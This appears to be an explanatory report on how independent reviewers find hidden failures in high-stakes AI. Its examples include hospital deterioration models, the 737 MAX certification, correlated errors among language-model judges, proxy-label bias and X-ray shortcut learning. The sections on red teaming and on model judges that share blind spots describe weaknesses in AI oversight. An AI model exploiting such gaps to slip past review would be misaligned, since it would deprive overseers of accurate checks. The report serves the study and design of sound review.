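# Finding hidden failures in high-stakes AI: how independent review works and when it is needed

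## What a hidden failure is and what reviewers do

Independent review of an AI system is an examination by people who did not build, buy or sell the system and do not depend on its approval. It matters most in high-stakes uses, where a wrong output can injure or kill people, or cut them off from an essential service, before anyone can correct it.

Every high-stakes AI system makes some errors, and an organisation can plan for the ones it knows about more easily than for hidden ones. A failure mode is a particular way in which a system can produce a harmful result, described by its cause and its effect. "The model scores patients too low when a blood test comes back late" is a failure mode because somebody could check it, whereas "the model is sometimes wrong" is too vague. A blind spot is a failure mode that the tests and monitoring in place would not reveal. A failure mode may be a blind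 spot for a hospital even if it is well known at the company that sold it the software.

### Where these systems are at work

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,203 US hospitals, conducted between April and October 2025. About 81% used AI of some kind. The share using generative AI, which produces new text, rose from 32% to 77% in a year. The most common use was software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note (73%), while 70% of hospitals used AI to predict which inpatients were at risk of getting worse. Over half used it to help interpret medical images, and 41% to recommend treatments. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November on a survey showing that physicians' own use also rose sharply that year. Many physicians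 consult AI when making clinical decisions, despite concerns about its accuracy.

US forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the software merges radar signals, satellite and drone images and other intelligence into one picture, ranks possible targets, and proposes a unit and a weapon for each strike. The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Officers are meant to review every target, but Klare quotes a researcher who fears that their approval could become a formality.

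Utilities mostly use AI to forecast and inspect. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every way they use it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Known uses in the state include predicting power cuts and analysing drone footage to manage vegetation. AI is also entering the control room. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a tool that sorts alarms by urgency and answers operators' questions in plain English, and *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A reviewer who arrives at such a utility after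 an accident will have little to examine.

### How a predictive model is built and scored

ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, defines predictive AI as the use of statistical analysis and machine learning to classify people or give each of them a risk score. Suppose a developer wants to warn hospital staff about patients who will deteriorate within a day. The developer collects old records, each with a patient's measurements (heart rate, blood tests, age) and a note of what happened next. A program uses some of these records, the training data, to adjust the model's internal numbers until its scores closely match the recorded outcomes. The developer holds back the rest as test data, which are needed to tell whether the model has learned a general pattern or only fitted the quirks of the training data. Finally, the developer picks a threshold, the score above which the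 model raises an alert.

Here are invented counts for 1,000 patients in the test data:

| | Patient deteriorated | Patient did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| No alert | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 120, or 33%. Staff who answer these alerts will find nothing wrong two times out of three. A lower threshold would catch more of the ten missed patients but would usually add false alarms too, so choosing a threshold partly means deciding how much staff time is worth spending to catch another patient.

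Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the event is rare. This model is correct for 910 patients in 1,000, but a useless model that never raised an alert would be correct for 950.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. At a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same model might still catch 80% of them and raise a false alarm for the same share of the others as before (80 in 950, about 8%). For every 1,000 patients, it would then produce 8 correct alerts and about 83 false ones, and its positive predictive value would fall from 33% to about 9%, even though the software had not changed.

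The ten missed patients are not by themselves a hidden failure, because the hospital can see the number in the table and keep up its ordinary bedside checks. But if eight of the ten were on dialysis and nobody had broken the counts down by type of patient, the failure among dialysis patients would be hidden, because the table would look the same.

### How a general-purpose language model differs

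A general-purpose language model, the software behind chatbots and many note-writing tools, builds its answer piece by piece from estimates of which text is likely to come next. Testers cannot easily draw up a table of counts for it. The deterioration model receives the same few measurements for every patient, while a language model accepts anything a person can type or paste, so testers can try only a small sample of the possible inputs. Most products also pick among the likely continuations partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and testers must ask it many times. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an error, because a discharge summary may contain thirty correct statements and one wrong dose.

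The product also keeps changing. A supplier may replace the model or the software around it without the buyer doing anything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to write down the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat the finding as void once those conditions change. This is demanding because the buyer then needs a way to learn that something has changed.

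### Three kinds of blind spot

Some failures go untested because nobody imagined them. For example, a hospital's laboratory might start reporting a blood test in different units, and the deterioration model would read the new numbers as if they were in the old units. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, traces many problems to assumptions that developers make, sometimes unconsciously, about the data and the users. Developers can't plan tests for assumptions they haven't noticed.

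In other cases people imagined the failure and did not test for it. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, covering race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told a workshop that when advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. In the workshop's proceedings, the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research says that people usually measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. She argues that some information about a serious risk is far better than none, which is a good reason to run a test even if it would be imprecise.

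Finally, a failure may stay hidden because someone who sees it doesn't tell the people who need to know. A night nurse might notice that the alerts come too late for dialysis patients, learn to ignore them, and tell colleagues but not the developer. Or an engineer might find a fault before launch that is left out of the report the buyer reads. MITRE observes that planning for failure makes people uncomfortable, so they avoid talking about it. Brundage and colleagues note that readers can rarely tell from published information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

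Each kind of hidden failure calls for a different search. To find unreported failures, the reviewer interviews staff and reads complaints, incident logs and early drafts, which is often the cheapest part of the review. To find untested ones, the reviewer compares the list of known risks with the list of tests and looks for risks that no test covers. Unimagined failures are the hardest to find because there is no list to start from. Finding them tends to take people with different experience, a deliberate attempt to break the system, or a period of watching it on live cases.

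### Who does the testing

The developer tests first and has the best access to the training data, the model's internals, earlier versions and the engineers, but it also wants to sell the product. The buyer knows its own patients, equipment or network and can test the system with them, though often without seeing inside it. Buyers vary in how much they test. ASTP reported that most US hospitals using predictive AI had checked models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had checked all or most of their models.

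An outsider has less reason to want a particular answer but usually starts with less information. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance firms say their work is hindered by a lack of access, which arises partly because the companies under review worry about commercial secrets. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, still writes that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement developers' expertise.

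*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of review. In first-party review, a company assesses itself. In second-party review, the assessor has a contract with the company under review, and in third-party review it does not. According to the paper, people sometimes use "independent audit" for both second-party and third-party review. A reader of an audit report should therefore find out who paid for it and whether the auditor hopes for more work from the same client.

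### Audit, red teaming, certification and assurance

People use these four words loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. The examples below all concern software that a hospital might buy.

| Term | Meaning | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A systematic check of records, systems and practices against a claim or a standard | Did the developer test the model on the 1,000 patients it reports, and did it catch 40 of the 50 cases? |
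| Red teaming | A deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail | What wording in a patient's notes makes the summary leave out an allergy? |
| Certification | A formal statement by an independent body that something has met a set standard | Does this product meet the published standard for its type? |
| Assurance | Evidence and argument, given to someone who must rely on a system, that it is fit for a stated use | Is there good enough reason to let these alerts decide whom the emergency team sees first? |

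Assurance is the broadest of the four, and the other three can supply evidence for it. None of them can replace the rest. An auditor who works from a fixed list of criteria may pass a system whose worst failure is not on the list. A red team may find that failure, but a few successful attacks are not enough to estimate how often it will happen in ordinary use. Definitions of red teaming also vary. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, describes red teamers as experts who take an attacker's point of view. In a hospital or a control room, the search must also cover accidents, because a tired clerk can enter the fatal input by mistake.

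Certificates cause the most confusion. In DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the UK's technology department, a certificate can cover a product, a service, an organisation or an individual. Groves and colleagues use the word only for people's competence. So a supplier may truthfully call its staff or management process certified when no one has certified the product. A regulator's approval of a medical device is a legal decision, separate from certification.

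### The order of a review

The client first decides whether it needs an outside reviewer. It considers what harm the system could do and whether its own tests and the developer's would reveal the cause. The reviewer then starts by reading the existing evidence, because this takes little effort and may make further testing unnecessary. For example, if the developer trained the model to predict the wrong thing, there is little point in testing it on a hospital ward.

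Next, the reviewer tests the system at the site where it will be used. This can begin with old records from the site and move on to a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases but decision-makers do not see its output. Later tests include the decision-makers, because a correct alert does not help if the nurse has stopped reading alerts. The reviewer also checks the data, the suppliers' components and the connected equipment, since any of these can give a sound model a wrong input. Red teaming is most productive after this, when the team knows how the site works and can guess where the system will fail.

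The reviewer then has to judge what the results prove, including those from tests in which nothing went wrong. The reviewer and the client agree on access, payment and publication before the work begins, so the client must know in advance what each step will require. Brundage and colleagues recommend another review after major changes, such as a new release, and after serious incidents.

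## Why developers and buyers miss failures, and the case for outsiders

The argument for outside review has four steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Developers test a system against the same assumptions they used to design it. They also choose what to test and when to stop, even though they gain if the system is approved. Buyers often can't see the evidence they would need to check the developer's work. An outsider with access to the system avoids at least some of these limits, and so may find failures that developers and buyers miss.

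### Developers test what they have assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an assumption can survive testing. Its MCAS flight-control software, which was not AI, could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. DW reports that investigators suspected it had done so because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, attributes the crashes partly to faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. If engineers assume that a crew will correct a fault within seconds, they will rate the fault as manageable and see little reason to test a slower crew.

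The software researchers Knight and Leveson argue more generally in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that if programmers are likely to make a certain mistake, the people who write the tests are likely to make it too. They cite a study of eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. They concede that nobody had data showing whether any kind of testing reduces such shared faults, so the argument rests on a plausible mechanism and a few cases.

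Insiders usually know the system best, which is an obvious objection to relying on outside reviewers. Sometimes insiders also know about the failure. According to AirInsight (2020), the House report found that people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS that the company dismissed or did not adequately address. An outside reviewer who interviews the engineers can pass on concerns their managers ignored. But a reviewer who only reads documents and runs tests will probably know less than the people who built the system, and may add little.

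### People who gain from approval choose the questions

The best evidence on this step comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, pooled findings from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Only four papers in the review covered harms, and it was unclear from them whether sponsorship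 made a difference.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the sponsored studies and the others in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random, followed them up or reported all the planned outcomes. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks of study quality do not detect. In The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*, they suggest that this bias can come from, among other things, how the sponsor frames the question, designs the study and analyses the data.

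Companies may pay mainly for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work, which could innocently explain part of the gap. The same explanation could apply to a later comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

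Neither study is about AI, but the same opportunities exist there. The seller of a model that predicts patient deterioration could compare it with no warning system, even though the hospital already uses a paper scoring chart that works nearly as well. Every number in the seller's report could be correct, and a reviewer who checked only the calculations would pass it. The reviewer also needs to ask which comparison the hospital would have chosen.

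There is less evidence that developers stop looking for failures too early, and most of it comes from individual cases. The House committee named production pressure among the causes of the 737 MAX's flaws. Brundage and colleagues write that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information, so hiring an outsider doesn't always take these choices away from the developer.

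### Buyers often cannot see the evidence

Boeing's customers had little chance of finding the fault. According to AirInsight, the House report found that Boeing lacked transparency with them. Buyers of AI have a similar problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to judge whether its result would hold elsewhere. Even in medicine, which has more experience with open evidence than AI does, the study of highly cited trials found that only 5 of 409 industry-funded trials had data available to others.

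A buyer can run its own tests, but one hospital may treat too few dialysis patients in a year to notice that a model misses most of those who deteriorate. The developer, with records from many hospitals, could find this out quickly if someone thought to check. This part of the argument is weaker for large buyers, such as an air force or a national health service, because they can make access to test records a condition of the contract.

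### What an outsider adds

Outside researchers have found serious failures that sellers had not reported. For example, a sepsis-warning model from the hospital-software company Epic performed much worse in their tests than the company had said. For much the same reason, the US Defense Department keeps its weapons-testing office separate from the programmes that buy the weapons.

Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too, so the case for outside review is a case for reviewers whose income doesn't depend on what they find. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether reviewers' financial interests affected the results of medical research reviews, but still advised readers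 to prefer reviews by people without such interests.

### An outside reviewer who saw too little

The 737 MAX had an outside reviewer, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it. The FAA certified it in March 2017, but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, who checked their own company's aircraft on the agency's behalf.

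After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and foreign aviation authorities to investigate. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the project had too few FAA specialists, with too little awareness of MCAS. It also found evidence of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held FAA authority. DW reports that Boeing changed the design of MCAS during certification. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, report that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. An FAA engineer could therefore have read every page carefully and still missed the danger.

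The panel did not rule out letting manufacturers test their own products for a regulator. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes it as saying that, with adequate FAA oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". Delegation is hard to avoid when the manufacturer has most of the engineers. On this account, the FAA's mistake was to delegate so much that it could no longer judge the work it got back.

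Critics of outside review also argue that approval breeds false confidence, and the 737 MAX case supports them. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee answered that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. AI testing can also breed false confidence. At the National Academies workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI warned that using AI models to generate cases for red teaming could create a false sense of security if testers ignored the depth, breadth and timeliness of the examination.

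The best remedy is to limit the approval to what the review supports. A reviewer can state which version they tested, on whom, and what they did not examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. A buyer who knows an audit's level is less likely to mistake a review of the developer's paperwork for an investigation.

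### Separate people can make the same mistakes

A reviewer with full access and no stake in the result may still overlook what the developer overlooked, because both find the same things difficult.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested a popular idea in safety engineering. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million.

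Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

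To work out how often several programs should fail together by chance, let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. The chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum, over all 27 programs, of the chance that this program fails and the other 26 do not. The chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails. With the experiment's failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

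Some of the shared mistakes were simple. Students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. In their first analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail from one shared cause.

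The experiment used students, short programs and a single problem. The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of the voting method, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group had also found that failures were not independent, in programs written using a method close to the one Avizienis recommended.

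Separate versions still reduced failures. In figures from the reply, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a vote of three. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 0.000001. For someone hiring a reviewer, the lesson is that a second opinion helps, but much less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

The comparison between programmers and reviewers is an analogy, but it suggests two simple precautions. A reviewer can list the ways a system might fail before reading the developer's list, which would otherwise steer their thinking. The client can also choose reviewers whose training differs from the developers', since a dialysis nurse and a data scientist will probably overlook different things.

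### Using one language model to check another

Reviewers who must grade thousands of answers from a language model often use another model to do it, because paying people to read them all would cost too much. The method works best if the two models make different mistakes. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones.

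Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, nine judges give nine votes, and if it is 1 they give one. Kohli measured 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would almost never have been.

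Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine model judges had only about 2.7 effective votes. By a rougher estimate, panels of people had about twice as many effective votes as the panel of models.

Newer models also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models with Jev, a different kind of model that gives only probabilities and writes no reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the two kinds to make different mistakes. But on the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models repeated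 the errors too.

Two studies have tested whether AI-written programs fail independently, as Knight and Leveson did with students' programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. A vote among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing different models helped more than using one model several times.

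*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong support for the method. But much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting did little to correct mistakes that many programs shared.

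Agreement between two models is weak evidence that an answer is right. Many review teams have people check only the answers on which the models disagree, which misses every error the models share. People should also check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree, to estimate how often both models are wrong.

### When outside review is worth its cost

Not every tool should get a full outside review. Review takes time, and if a warning system works, the delay can hurt patients who could have benefited from it. At the National Academies workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called cost a significant barrier and said that how much an assessment reveals often depends on how much someone spends on it.

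Four questions help to decide. Here they are for two invented hospital systems:

| | Drafts replies to billing questions | Ranks inpatients for the emergency team |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm from a wrong output? | A wrong charge | A preventable death |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Yes, with a refund | No |
| Would anyone notice the error? | Usually, because patients complain | Often not, because very ill patients sometimes die even with good care |
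| How many people are exposed? | Thousands a year | Thousands a year |

The third question deserves the most weight, because an organisation that notices an error quickly can usually stop it. Suppose the ranking system would save two lives a month if it worked, so a three-month delay for review would lead to six deaths. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, that the review has a 50% chance of finding it, and that the fault would otherwise kill five people a month for two years before anyone noticed. The review would save 0.10 × 0.50 × 5 × 24 = 6 lives on average, the same number as would be lost to the delay. If staff would notice the fault within two months anyway, the review would save only 0.5 lives on average and would not justify the delay.

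Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but rough guesses show which ones matter and that a hospital can gain a lot by shortening the delay. Reviewers can start while the supplier is still installing the system, or the hospital can launch it first on one ward where staff check every patient anyway. If a fault would cause severe, irreversible harm that nobody would notice, the review should come before full use, even if a fault seems unlikely. A system whose errors are mild, visible and reversible can usually go without a review, unless so many people use it that small harms add up.

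Competent reviewers are also scarce. The FAA could not find enough specialists for one of the most important aircraft in the world, and AIN (2019) reports that the expert panel recommended a review of the workforce in the office that oversaw Boeing. A weak review may be worse than none if a hospital relies on it and drops its own checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill gaps in their expertise, and they want an accreditation scheme for auditors. Hospitals that buy the same product could also share the cost of one thorough review, but each should still test the product on its own patients, because a mistake in the shared review would affect all of them.

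## Checking what a score measures and which cases it hides

The reviewer's first technical task is to check what the reported accuracy measures. A model can be right 91% of the time, as its supplier reports, and still be unfit for the job. It may predict something other than what the buyer cares about, depend on a cue that will be absent in the cases that matter most, or miss most patients of one kind, who are too few to affect the average much. The reviewer can look for these problems in the supplier's existing data before testing the model at the buyer's site.

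### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Hospital records often lack the outcome that matters, so developers use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that takes its place.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm did not use race. Patients with risk scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and a doctor decided for the others above the 55th percentile.

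The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. They compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers to getting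 care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system.

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from the actual 17.7% to a simulated 46.5%. As a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

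| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, which is appropriate for a programme meant for sick patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, and the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%.

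An outside evaluation by the Society of Actuaries had already missed this. It compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Evaluators who use the developer's label will also miss whatever that label leaves out. Obermeyer and colleagues, who had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, found the bias by checking the scores against health records that the algorithm had not been trained to predict.

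The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which showed the same pattern. Every practical label has errors, so the reviewer needs to ask which patients' illness the label is likely to understate.

### Cues that accompany the disease

Even when the label is sound, a model can predict it using a shortcut, a rule that works on the test data because some cue accompanies the disease there. The cue is not a sign of the disease, so the rule can fail on other data. The best-known demonstrations come from chest X-rays. Researchers usually score these models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

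Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels marked 34% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia but only 1% of the NIH images. On new images from both hospitals combined, the model had an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure was higher because telling the hospitals apart was a good way to guess who had pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

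A second model could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. To test whether such clues affected the diagnosis, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899, but it was only 0.641 at a third hospital system.

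An even more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that models trained this way lost half their predictive performance on images from other sources. When the researchers took the small markers that label the left or right side of the body and swapped them between infected and uninfected patients' images, the models' answers changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

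A shortcut can also come from treatment. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that a radiologist reviewing one model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore performed worse on untreated patients, who can die of the condition.

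To tell whether a cue is a problem, the reviewer has to know what the buyer will use the model for. A drain is a good clue for a researcher counting past cases, but it is useless in an emergency department because patients arrive without one.

### What studies of newer models find

These early studies tested models trained to read X-rays using at most a few hundred thousand images. Foundation models learn from much larger and more varied collections before developers adapt them to particular tasks. They still rely on the chest drain as a cue, even though broader training might be expected to make them less dependent on any single one.

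Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight medical foundation models, and the best reached an AUC of 0.964 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Of the patients with a collapsed lung, 74% had a chest tube, compared with 11% of the others. A program that only looked for tubes would have classified 81% of the images correctly. Li and colleagues compared small collapses with and without a tube and found that the models were using tubes as a shortcut to classify the images. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models trained on pairs of images and text, and all but one did better on images with chest tubes.

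Shortcuts also turn up outside chest X-rays. Alutaibi and Alazmi (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, pooled three public sets of retinal photographs and compared five models, the best of which was 95.5% accurate. One warning sign was that all five models detected every case of diabetic eye disease in the test set. When they audited their data, they found that image width in pixels was enough to identify the disease with 99.98% accuracy, because almost all the diseased eyes came from one source. They rebuilt the study from a single source and withdrew their original conclusion. Their audit shows that developers can find such failures themselves if they look.

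For language models that also accept images, the equivalent check is to remove the image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to six models, using 175 questions from a medical journal that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without. An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is the better response in a clinic.

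There are several possible explanations for the 38%. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, since many are online, or they may have learned which diagnoses tend to be the right answer. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the same as guessing, which supports the second explanation. They also changed the pictures in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%, although some of the new pictures may have been harder to read.

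Some use of text is legitimate, as a doctor also considers a patient's age and symptoms before looking at a scan. But a high score doesn't prove that the model can read the scan. Gu and colleagues add that newer models improved on older ones even under these tests, so some of the progress on medical benchmarks is real.

Test-makers have found the problem hard to remove. *NeuroQA* (2026) deliberately removed clues from the wording of its questions about brain scans, but answering from the text alone still scored 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for guessing. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a model that used no scans as equal to clinicians on this test.

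More recent evidence from real patients is more limited. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 difficult cases to seven leading models and had physicians grade the answers. The models tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image, and they followed a misleading patient history even when the image contradicted it. Their wrong answers were fluent and expressed no doubt. The researchers chose cases they expected the models to get wrong, so the results can't show how often such errors happen in practice. The study also comes from a company that invites AI developers to test their products on its unpublished cases. It is most useful as a list of errors for reviewers to test for.

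### How a good average hides a rare form

Data can contain unrecognised groups of cases, and a model may do much worse on some of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. It can happen because the model relies on a shortcut, or because a group is rare, hard to see or badly labelled. One of their models detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures.

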